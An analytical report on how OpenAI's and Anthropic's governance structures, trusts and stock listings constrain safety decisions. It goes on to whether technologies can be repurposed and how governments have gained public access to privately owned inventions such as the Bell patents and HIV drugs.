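The evidence that investors defeated a safety decision is weak, though people often describe the crisis that way. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the two explanations may overlap. Under either explanation, the board had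 full legal authority but could not keep its decision in place for a week.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

Investors without votes also helped to change the structure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion funding round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had already proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the company, but it dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both can go to court to protect a charity's assets.

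In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which ended the cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. It also kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal, but set conditions. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A committee of the foundation can order the company to halt a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to these arrangements.

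These powers go well beyond what ordinary company law provides, but the people who hold them are not very independent. At the start, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The foundation also has a financial stake in the company's success. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 10% would have cost the foundation about $13 billion that it could otherwise have given away. The real test will come when managers want to release a model and the committee refuses. No such dispute became public when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

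Elon Musk, a co-founder who had donated about $38 million, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken a promise to remain a charity. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken such a promise. The attorneys general remain the outsiders best placed to hold the foundation to its mission.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

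Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust and has no nonprofit parent. The trust's five trustees hold a single share that they cannot sell and that pays them nothing, so the trust, unlike OpenAI's foundation, gains nothing when the company's value rises.

The trust has less control over its fourth seat on Anthropic's board than press reports usually suggest, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, which carries an Associated Press report. Press reports usually say that the trust elects four of the seven directors.

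| Seats on the board | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust |
| 1 | The trust, if the board's nominating committee consents |
| 3 | Other shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders |

The founders will probably control the nominating committee, and the trust also needs the committee's consent to remove the director in the fourth seat. If the trustees want to stop a release that the founders support, they cannot order managers to stop it. They can replace the three directors they elect directly, but they need one more vote, from a director the nominating committee approved. Even if they get it, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi. Employees vote on such matters through a special class of shares, which Anthropic distributes largely according to how much stock each employee has pledged to charity.

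One share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many shares the public buys. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast those votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can outvote every other shareholder. This arrangement starts to end when no more than two founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. After that, only about a third of the directors will face election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the board.

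All this protects the founders from investors but does little to protect the public from the founders. The founders still have money at stake. Chief executive Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, worth about $20 billion at the price Anthropic set for its stock market listing. He has promised 80% of his stake to charity, which would leave him about $4 billion. Investors cannot dismiss him for slowing down, but he and the causes he supports would still lose money if the share price fell.

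### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose?

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. The law requires their directors to balance profit against other interests but does not specify how much weight to give each. A court will normally accept the directors' decision if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve.

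Only shareholders can sue over this balance. In a private company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier to sue. At the listing price, the required holding fell from 2% of the company, worth about $22 billion, to about 24,000 shares, worth $2 million.

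A small group of shareholders who care about safety could now afford to bring a case, though they might well lose. Someone injured by an unsafe model cannot sue on this ground without owning enough stock, and would otherwise have to rely on ordinary liability law. Most large shareholders bought the stock to make money, so they have little reason to complain about lax safety unless they expect an accident to cost them more than the precautions would.

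Anthropic's purpose, to develop AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, is also broad enough to give directors a lot of discretion. The company argues that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. A director who believes this could defend either a delay or a faster release as serving the purpose.

The public benefit corporation form is more useful to directors who already want to put safety first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Boston 25 News, draws a comparison with Twitter's sale to Musk. He says the offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests and refused, though the law probably would not have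 required them to refuse.

### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and sold about $81 billion of shares, the largest initial public offering on record. OpenAI decided to wait. Altman said 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public because of what safety required (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

That reason is plausible, because a listing takes up executives' time and exposes a company to quarterly forecasts. But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. In June it had said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In August its finance chief told employees that it would be public in 2027 and that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). That sum is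 about eleven times its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI could therefore afford to delay the listing, and it had been leaning that way before Altman gave safety as the reason.

Amodei thinks the listing will help Anthropic resist pressure because it gives the company more money. According to Hindustan Times, on the day trading began he promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The studies of workplace injuries support his point about money, but they also give reason to worry about pressure from analysts' forecasts, which Anthropic did not face before.

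Amodei's pledge is hard to reconcile with thezvi's conclusion, based on Anthropic's prospectus for investors, that the company will not slow down alone. Both could be true if Amodei meant that each model will get the checks it needs while the overall race continues. In the pledge, he does not name anyone outside Anthropic who decides when those checks are enough.

Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. It said it had already turned down business by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and by not building image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. The second example is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because a company short of computing power might drop a side product anyway. The prospectus gives no figure for safety spending.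 Anthropic said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

A dispute with the American military is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders can refuse a powerful customer. The company would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors the dispute could also drive away other customers. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, so the direct loss was small compared with this wider threat. But because the founders ran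 the company throughout, the dispute is evidence only of their own willingness to refuse, not of whether the trust could make them do so.

Investors did not seem to expect the mission to cost them much. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some might pay less for the shares because of Anthropic's legal duty to humanity, but the shares rose by more than 34% on their first day. Buyers may have thought that safety would help the business, or that Anthropic would not give up much profit for it, but we can't tell which from the price.

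### Influence without votes

Google and Amazon, Anthropic's largest partners, hold shares without voting rights, according to thezvi, so they have little or no say in its elections. They can still influence the company because it depends on their computers. Google is also a rival developer.

By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. Earlier counts were lower because they left out some commitments. Of the total, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Anthropic had roughly $237 billion after its listing and a $26 billion private sale of shares to Microsoft, Alphabet and several chip companies, counting the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September.

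Anthropic could therefore pay that bill more than three times over without selling anything, so the contracts do not force it to release a dangerous model next month. A pause of several years would be harder to sustain, because the company would still owe more than $800 billion after the first year and could not cancel much of it. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical Los Angeles Times commentary, focuses mainly on the risk that growth slows while these payments continue. Many customers can leave at any time, whatever the company's voting structure.

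Employees can work for or against safety. In 2023 OpenAI's employees defeated the board, but employees could equally threaten to leave a company that ignored danger. Owning shares gives them a financial reason not to. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, which gave them a personal reason to care about the share price that week.

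### Ben & Jerry's and Novo Nordisk

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry instead that under these structures, people whom investors did not choose will waste investors' money and may damage the mission too. They find only one earlier company that gave such people power over investors, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it left the brand's social mission to an independent board that picked its own successors. In 2021 that board backed an end to sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states pulled pension money out of Unilever, which then sold the Israeli business to a local company. Investors were worse off, and the local company continued the sales that the board had wanted to end.

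The Ben & Jerry's case shows that an owner may find a way around a mission board without abolishing it. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and Ben & Jerry's board was weaker than OpenAI's foundation because Unilever could sell part of the business without the board's agreement.

There is more evidence on foundation-owned companies, which are common in Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but 77% of the votes. Research led by the Danish economist Steen Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies survive longer than others, borrow less and keep their managers longer, without earning noticeably less. The lower borrowing is encouraging because injuries rose with debt in American workplaces. But founders may have left their strongest companies to foundations, and these studies measured financial health rather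 than harm to customers.

Foundation ownership has not kept Novo Nordisk out of trouble. In 2023 the British drug industry's trade association suspended the company for two years over how it promoted a weight-loss drug. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation pushed out the chairman and six other directors because it wanted faster change. A foundation that has been patient for decades can still act like an impatient shareholder when a competitor gets ahead. OpenAI's foundation could do the same, since most of its wealth depends on one company in a much faster-moving industry.

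### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some people who worry about AI safety think these structures make no difference. They argue that a leading model costs so much that only profit-seeking investors and technology companies can pay for it. If a developer gives up profit for safety, these funders will back a rival, and the developer's best staff will move there for the computing power. They conclude that any company still at the frontier must be maximising profit, regardless of its charter. On this view, the structures may even do harm by making politicians think the companies already serve the public.

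OpenAI's history fits the argument well. Its board lost to a supplier and its own staff, and it dropped its cap on returns when it needed more money. Anthropic's decision to stop promising a pause also fits. But a company can earn somewhat less than the maximum profit and still survive. If the leading companies triple their computing power every year, a company that gives up 5% of its computing power for safety is about 17 days behind where it would have been, and one that gives up half is more than seven months behind. The gap could widen if customers leave in the meantime, but a 17-day delay is unlikely to ruin a company.

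According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei goes further and says that safety wins customers because businesses want models they can understand and control. This is a good argument about mistakes that customers notice, but it does not cover precautions that mainly protect outsiders. A special structure would be most useful for those precautions.

The argument is therefore most convincing about expensive precautions. Leaders whom investors cannot dismiss could test for several weeks longer than a profit-maximiser would, so a structure that keeps them in place may be worth having. A year's pause would put far more customers, staff and funding at risk, so even a determined board would probably pause that long only if the company had a large lead or its rivals had stopped too.

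## Can a technology be separated from the purpose it was built for?

A new owner can change a product's price immediately, but may struggle to remove the aims its maker built into the design. Many of the writers on this question are on the political left and want to know whether a socialist society could use machines designed under capitalism. A hospital or city adopting commercial software faces a smaller version of the same problem.

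### Keeping the machines and changing the purpose

Srnicek and Williams (2015), in *Inventing the Future*, want the left to redirect existing technology to common ends. They expect most technology to allow more uses than its designers had in mind, though they do not think it is neutral. Automation is their best example. A machine that does the work of ten clerks leaves them without wages if its owner keeps the savings, but gives them free time if a tax on the savings pays everyone a basic income. Viewpoint Magazine's critical review, *The Future Has Already Happened*, agrees that automation without such an income only dispossesses people, but doubts that the income would help as much as Srnicek and Williams expect.

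Critics of socialism have long argued that an economy is too complex for anyone to plan. Phillips and Rozworski, in *The People's Republic of Walmart*, reply that the largest companies already plan on a vast scale. Walmart's shops, for example, do not bid against one another for goods from its warehouses. They conclude that large-scale planning works, and that the open question is whether it can be democratic. A review of the book, *Reclaiming Central Planning from the Corporations* (RealClearBooks, 2019), contrasts Amazon with the American retailer Sears, whose chief executive split it into units that competed with one another. Sears went bankrupt in 2018, but it was also losing customers to Amazon and Walmart, so its failure is weak evidence about planning.

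Walmart's plans also depend on markets outside the company. Walmart learns what people want from what they buy, and it compares suppliers by price. A government that took over Walmart alone could keep using this information, but one that took over every shop and supplier would have to replace it. Walmart's planning system is therefore easier to separate from its shareholders than from the market.

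Evgeny Morozov, who writes about the politics of technology, has related doubts about taking over the data systems of large platforms. His essay *Digital Socialism?* (2019) shifts attention from the data to who owns and designs the systems that produce it. Amazon's records, for example, show what people bought at a certain price from the products Amazon chose to show them, but not what people without money needed or whether a buyer would have preferred to repair the old product. A public agency could use the records to restock a warehouse, but it would need other ways of asking people what they want before it could plan much else.

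### Bridges and tomatoes

A design can also favour some people over others, whoever owns the technology. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave a famous example in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980). Robert Moses, who directed public works in New York for decades, built about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, wrote that Moses wanted to keep out twelve-foot-high buses and the poor and black New Yorkers who had no cars. If so, the bridges would still have blocked those buses under a later official who wanted everyone to reach the beach.

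The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that Moses did not need low bridges to exclude buses, because the rules already banned them from the parkways, and that buses could reach the beach by other roads. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, later compared the bridges on one of Moses's parkways with those on similar roads north of the city and found that Moses's were more than a foot lower on average. This fits Caro's story, which relies heavily on what one of Moses's aides told Caro, but it cannot show why Moses chose that height.

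Winner's argument does not depend on anyone intending harm, and the tomato harvester is a stronger example of it. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine starting in the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000 and lowered the cost of harvesting by $5 to $7 a ton. At a saving of $6 a ton, a grower would have to harvest more than 8,000 tons to earn back the price, so the machine suited only large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and the industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs by the end of the 1970s. Nobody seems to have planned this. Srnicek and Williams could reply that a tax on the savings might have supported the people who used to pick the tomatoes, but the tax would not have made the harvester useful on a small farm.

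Winner thought people could have designed machines like the harvester differently. He put the atomic bomb in another category, because any owner, capitalist or socialist, needs a strict chain of command to control one. He had a similar worry about nuclear power stations that run on recycled plutonium, because someone might steal the plutonium, and a government would be tempted to spy on workers and the public to prevent this, even if it owned the power stations. He did not claim that all technology is like this, and he accepted that people may be able to change some parts of a system but not others.

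### Who controls a machine tool?

Factories use machine tools, such as lathes, to cut metal parts. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) is a history of how engineers automated these tools. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric and a few smaller companies developed a method called record-playback. A skilled machinist made one part while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them to make copies. In numerical control, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated in 1952, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on the tape as numbers, so no machinist had to make a part first.

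Numerical control won, partly for technical reasons. The air force wanted complicated aircraft parts that record-playback could not make, and numerical control was expected to save more on the equipment that holds and guides each piece of metal. The air force also spent at least $62 million developing and spreading it between 1949 and 1959. Noble thinks managers also wanted to take control of the work away from machinists, who could slow production down. An engineer who had worked on both systems at General Electric told him that numerical control let management set the speed and output, which machinists still controlled under record-playback.

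The demand for complicated parts may explain the aircraft industry's choice, but it does not explain why small workshops never got the simpler system. The wish for control could explain that, and so could the subsidy, because manufacturers built what the air force paid for. Noble's interviews show that the wish for control was real, but not that record-playback would have succeeded without it.

Events in the factories suggest that owners could not fully build their aims into the machines. Numerically controlled machines still needed skilled operators, who corrected mistakes and adjusted for worn tools. Some operators turned the speed dial down to 70% or 80% of the programmed rate, and some managers responded by programming the machines at 130%.

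Noble also compared two factories that used the same types of computerised machine tool. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers did not let operators edit the programs and often locked the controls. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators learned programming and routinely changed the programs to suit themselves. The Norwegian metalworkers' union had hired a government computing centre to study the new technology and had won the right to take part in decisions about such machines. State ownership alone probably does not explain the difference, since Noble called the arrangement unusual even for Norway and gave much of the credit to the strong local union.

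Noble later expanded his research into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984), and Kuttner and James Fallows disputed its conclusions in an exchange of letters. Kuttner, who ran a toolmaking company, wrote that aerospace factories like the ones Noble had studied owned fewer than 10% of the machines in use, and that numerical control made the work in small workshops more skilled. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but thought Noble had overstated how far automation must deskill workers.

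### Supply chains that depend on low wages

Bernes (2013) argues that companies built global supply chains largely to find the lowest wages and to get around workers who resist. Workers who took over these chains would be running a system that depends on paying some of them far less than others.

Suppose a shirt takes an hour to sew, wages are $15 an hour at home and $2 abroad, and shipping costs $1 a shirt. Sewing it abroad saves $12. If wages were equal, sewing it abroad would cost $1 more, and nobody would have a reason to ship it. Ports and ships also reflect the wage gap. Bernes points out that the United States has so much port capacity on its west coast because the factories are in Asia, and that a different pattern of trade would probably need different ports and smaller ships.

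But there are reasons to move goods besides low wages. Copper has to come from wherever the ore is, and one factory that makes a rare medicine for the whole world may be cheaper than fifty small ones. Ships, cranes and tracking software would still be useful for such cargo. Bernes was answering the philosopher Alberto Toscano, who thinks logistics could be reconfigured, and he is right that people who hold this view have to show what the new uses would be. Even Bernes does not think all the equipment is useless, since he proposes an inventory of what is available locally to find out what people could keep or convert.

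He also objects that nobody can take over only part of the system. A region that seized its factories and ports would still have to buy goods from capitalist companies abroad, and to pay for them it would have to produce exports as cheaply as its competitors. He is writing about revolution, but a city that takes over its own port faces a milder version of this problem, because it does not control the ports it trades with.

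### How users changed Minitel

Winner thought people have by far the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, and that this freedom largely disappears once they have invested money and formed habits. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg thinks users can reopen some of those early choices. His *From Information to Communication* describes how this happened in France with Minitel, a small screen and keyboard connected to the telephone line.

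The French telephone company delivered the first 4,000 Minitel terminals in 1981 and ten years later had given away more than five million. The government wanted to bring the public into the "information age" and to create work for telephone manufacturers. It expected people to look up information, and they did use the electronic telephone directory. But in 1982 hackers turned the technical support function of one information service into a way for users to write to each other. The service's operators adopted the idea and made a fortune, and others copied them, often offering sexual chat. In the summer of 1985 so many people were using these services that the network crashed and cut off banks and government agencies. By 1987, messaging took up 40% of the hours households spent on the system, although only a minority of users used it.

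Some decisions made this change easier. The designers gave the Minitel's keys general names such as "Next Screen" instead of tying them to the telephone directory, and the telephone company let almost any business connect a computer and share the fees. Prestel, a similar British system, did not at first let outside computers connect, and it gained only 76,000 subscribers in five years. But Prestel's users also had to buy a decoder for their televisions, so openness was not the only difference.

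Minitel shows that people can use a technology in ways its designers didn't plan, but it is weaker evidence that they can turn a commercial product to a public end. The state had not built it simply for profit, and sexual chat was profitable but not obviously a public good. Some later uses fit the idea better, such as when students coordinated a national strike through a newspaper's messaging service in 1986. The change in use also cost the telephone company little, because it earned money whether people were reading train times or flirting. A company that lost money from a new use would have a reason to block it.

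### A test for separability

These cases suggest a practical test. One can go through the tool's main features, asking whether someone with the new purpose would want each one, and then see what the tool can do without those that serve only the original owner's gain. In the Lynn factory, that feature was the lock on the controls, and Kongsberg's experience suggests that the machines would still have cut metal well without it. A shipping route that exists only because of a wage gap has no purpose once the gap closes, but most of its ships can be used on other routes.

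Some features serve both purposes. Numerical control let factories make complicated parts and also gave managers more power over machinists, so removing it would have meant giving up those parts too. The remedy was to change who could edit the programs. The test also doesn't cover Winner's worry about the bomb and plutonium, because strict control of them protects people whether or not anyone profits. A new owner should therefore also ask what running the tool requires, whoever runs it.

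The algorithms that recommend videos on commercial platforms typically narrow millions of videos to a few hundred, predict how a user will respond to each, and rank them with a formula that combines the predictions. Suppose a public broadcaster has the legal right to use one of these algorithms and wants to recommend videos that people will later consider worth their time.

| Feature | Would the broadcaster want it? |
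|---|---|
| Search that narrows down millions of videos | Yes |
| Predictions of what a user will click and watch | Partly, because they help to find relevant videos |
| Ranking formula that rewards viewing time | No, it needs a different formula |
| Software that chooses and places advertisements | No |

The advertising software is easy to remove, and most of the engineering would survive. The ranking formula is harder to replace. Suppose one video would keep a user watching for 10 minutes and has a 20% chance of seeming worthwhile a week later, while another would keep them watching for 6 minutes and has a 60% chance. The platform's formula ranks the first video higher, but the broadcaster's should favor the second. An engineer could rewrite the formula quickly, but the platform may have no data to estimate those percentages. It records clicks automatically, but someone has to ask users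 whether a video was worthwhile, and most will not answer.

The platform's old purpose also shaped its videos. Creators have learned what the platform rewards, so the broadcaster would be choosing from a collection full of videos designed to hold attention. Experiments with altered feeds can show how users respond to a new formula, but creators may take much longer to change what they make.

The algorithm can therefore be partly separated from its original purpose. The broadcaster could keep the search and much of the prediction software, but it would have to build its own measure of what is worthwhile and keep using it when money is short. If it has to justify its budget with viewing figures, it may go back to rewarding viewing time, even without advertisers or shareholders.

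## How does the public get access to a technology that a company owns?

A public broadcaster that wants to change a platform's algorithm first needs the right to use it. If the owner won't grant that right, a government can try to buy it, order the owner to share it, or use the threat of an order to negotiate. Occasionally the owner gives the technology away. Delivering the technology to the people who need it has often been harder than getting permission to use it.

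### Purchase: the daguerreotype

Louis Daguerre invented the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph, in 1837 and tried to sell the instructions privately. He asked for 200,000 francs from a single buyer, or 1,000 francs each from 100 to 400 subscribers, but the sale failed. François Arago, a politician and scientist, argued that France should pay Daguerre and give the process to the world. In July 1839 the government bought the rights in return for pensions of 6,000 francs a year for Daguerre and 4,000 for his partner, with half as much for their widows. *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer 1998) calls this a patent purchase, but the state was paying at least partly for a secret, because Daguerre had been offering instructions.

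Each year, the pensions paid 5% of the lump sum Daguerre had wanted. In return, the process became free to use everywhere except England, where his patent stayed in force. Within months his manual was available in a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the chemistry and the lenses. Kremer thinks free access probably helped, though nobody can know how fast photography would have spread without it. The purchase may also have favoured the wrong process. William Fox Talbot's rival method made prints from negatives. It lost out, perhaps partly because he charged high fees, but photographers later adopted another method that used negatives.

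France had no reliable way to tell what the invention was worth. Kremer proposes an auction to solve this problem for modern patents, especially on medicines. Suppose a drug patent would earn any company that owned it $100 million. The government invites companies to submit sealed bids, and they bid about $100 million. It then offers the inventor twice that, $200 million. If the inventor accepts, the government holds a lottery. Nine times out of ten, it lets anyone make the drug. One time out of ten, the highest bidder has to buy the patent at the second-highest bid. The chance of having to buy the patent gives companies a reason to bid what they think it is worth. The government's average cost is about $190 million, because one time out of ten it gets back about $100 million from the sale.

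The inventor gets double the patent's profits because those profits understate its value to society. By Kremer's rough estimate, a drug that earns $100 million in profit is worth $270 million to its owner and patients together. Society loses about another $68 million because the high price shuts out people who would pay what the drug costs to make. When the patent becomes free, patients gain that $68 million and save the $100 million in profit. Allowing for the lottery, their average gain is $151 million, $39 million less than taxpayers spend. The public therefore loses money on a drug that would have been invented anyway. Paying double makes sense only if the larger reward leads companies to invent drugs they would otherwise have skipped.

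An inventor could also cheat in the auction by bribing a company to bid far too much, since the company would probably never have to pay. Kremer would base the government's offer on the third-highest bid, so that an inventor would have to bribe three companies. He would also forbid inventors to buy their patents back.

Kremer had more historical reason to worry about governments that pay too little. In 1802 South Carolina agreed to pay Eli Whitney $50,000 for the right to use his cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds. The next year the state stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid and had him arrested, although the legislature reversed course in 1804. Under Kremer's plan, owners could refuse the government's offer and keep their patents. That protects inventors but means the public cannot count on getting any particular drug.

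### Legal compulsion: the Bell patents

In 1949 the American government sued the Bell System, the telephone group owned by AT&T. Bell controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities, and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made more than 90% of telecommunications equipment. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T. In 1956 it settled instead for a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalty and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

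Bell gave up less than this suggests. The Defense Department relied on Bell's laboratories and had lobbied for the company. The attorney general had invited Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". Bell proposed licensing its patents and kept Western Electric.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how much other inventors built on the patents by counting citations, since new patents cite the earlier ones they build on. The study compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical field that had the same number of citations before the lawsuit. The two groups continued to receive similar numbers of citations until 1954, when Bell proposed the licences. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than they would have without the decree, or about 13.5 times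 a year per hundred patents instead of 11.5.

Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32%, and everyone else by about 6%. Before the decree, Bell had preferred to trade licences for other companies' patents, and new companies had few to trade. Four large companies that already had licensing arrangements with Bell did not cite its patents more, so it is unlikely that Bell's technologies had simply become more popular.

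Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Anyone could now make a telephone using Bell's patents, but independent manufacturers had no customers because Bell's operating companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by others. The published article (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also reports a lasting rise in innovation only outside telecommunications. The government sued again in 1974, and that case ended in the break-up of the Bell System.

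Companies may also need help using a patent. AT&T began licensing its transistor patents in 1952, before the decree, and held symposia to teach engineers about the technology. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) found that the transistor then spread much faster.

A government can also order a company to share its technology on terms between free access and full royalties. Under a 1975 settlement that Gilbert (2019) describes, Xerox let each competitor use any three of its copier patents for free and charged at most 1.5% of the competitor's sales for the use of other patents.

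### Threat and bargaining: HIV drugs

By 2000, drug combinations could keep people with HIV alive, but the companies that held the patents charged $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year. Only one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa received treatment, according to *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011). The paper was written partly by people who worked for organisations that campaigned for cheaper drugs or negotiated licences, so its judgments about the companies deserve more caution than its prices and dates.

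Patients and their allies had two sources of bargaining power. One was competition from Indian manufacturers, which could legally copy the drugs because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005. The other was compulsory licensing, in which a government lets someone else make a patented product as long as they compensate the owner. World trade rules allowed this, but many poorer countries feared that richer ones would punish them for doing it.

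South Africa passed a law in 1997 to make cheaper medicines available, and 41 drug companies sued to stop it. Activists turned the case into an international embarrassment for the companies. In early 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year, when the lowest public price from the patent holders was about $1,000. The companies dropped their lawsuit that April. In November, World Trade Organization members declared that governments could interpret the patent rules to protect public health.

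A government could get a lower price by threatening to license copies of a patented drug, without doing so. In August 2001 Brazil announced that it would license copies of nelfinavir, an HIV drug sold by Roche, and Roche cut the price by 40%. Brazil licensed copies of efavirenz in 2007 only after talks with Merck had failed. The licence saved the country about $30 million a year, according to *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*.

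Prices fell much more in some countries than in others. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* reports that between May 2001 and May 2002, the average cost of one drug combination fell from $12,569 to $1,484 in Haiti, but only from $3,914 to $3,820 in Mexico. A low price in India did not help a country that could not import the drugs or had not negotiated a similar deal.

Even at lower prices, someone had to pay for the drugs. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* recounts that United Nations agencies and major donors at first argued for spending the money on prevention. Activists helped change their minds, and large international funds began paying for treatment. The price of the cheapest standard combination later fell to $142 per person a year, according to *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*. At that price, drugs for five million people would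 cost $710 million a year, compared with at least $50 billion at the prices charged in 2000. By about 2010, more than five million people in developing countries were receiving treatment. Cheap copies made this affordable, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the new funding, because donors might not have paid at the old prices.

The Indian route became harder to use after 2005, when India had to start granting patents on new medicines. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010 with support from the health agency Unitaid, tries to replace it with voluntary agreements. Patent holders license their drugs to the pool, which lets several manufacturers make them for poorer countries for any agreed royalties. The pool also makes it easier to combine drugs from different companies in one pill. Indian companies had done this early because no product patents prevented it, while patients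 in rich countries waited until 2006 for a three-in-one pill with ingredients from rival patent holders.

In 2014 the Medicines Patent Pool obtained a licence for dolutegravir, one of the best newer HIV drugs, and by 2017 manufacturers had agreed to sell a combination containing it for about $75 per patient a year. But the pool cannot force a company to take part, and companies can leave out middle-income countries where they hope to charge more.

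### Donation: ivermectin

Merck gave away ivermectin, even though it fought to keep its price for another drug. The company had developed ivermectin for animals, but it also worked against river blindness, a disease caused by a parasitic worm that blackflies spread. In 1987 Merck promised to donate as much as people needed for as long as they needed it.

A company has more reason to give a drug away when it has less to lose. Merck probably lost few sales by donating its river blindness drug, because most people with the disease lived in poor, remote villages and could not have paid. The company already profited from sales to farmers and pet owners, and the donation could improve its reputation with governments, doctors and possible recruits. It had less reason to be generous with efavirenz, because Brazil was a paying customer.

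Merck asked several international agencies to help deliver the drug, but at first none came forward. This account comes from *Growth, Challenges, and Solutions over 25 Years of Mectizan* (Lawrence, Sodahlon and colleagues, 2015), written by staff of the programme that Merck then created. Merck paid to make the tablets, ship them to each country and clear them through the port. Health ministries, charities, the World Bank and other donors paid for most of the work after that, and villagers handed out many of the tablets.

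The product had to change too. Each person's dose depended on weight, but scales were expensive and worked badly on dusty, uneven ground. Researchers found that height was a good enough guide, so villagers used a pole marked with the number of tablets for each height. Distributors also struggled to split the large tablets and to open foil strips for hundreds of people at a time, so in 2003 Merck made smaller tablets and packed them in bottles of 500.

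By 2013 Merck had shipped enough tablets for more than 1.3 billion treatments, and river blindness had almost disappeared from the Americas. The programme now reaches more than 300 million people a year, including many treated for a second disease, according to *Implications of global health funding patterns*. Merck valued its first twenty years of donations at over $2 billion, at $1.50 a tablet, as *The Contributions of Onchocerciasis Control and Elimination Programs* reports, but the tablets may have cost much less to make.

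### Speed, cost and goodwill

| Case | Speed | Who paid | What still depended on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daguerreotype | About six months from public announcement to purchase | French taxpayers | Agreement to sell |
| Bell patents | Seven years from lawsuit to decree | Bell, through lost royalties | Access to telephone customers |
| HIV drugs | Three years from the South African lawsuit to its withdrawal | Patients, governments and donors, at lower prices | Licences for newer drugs |
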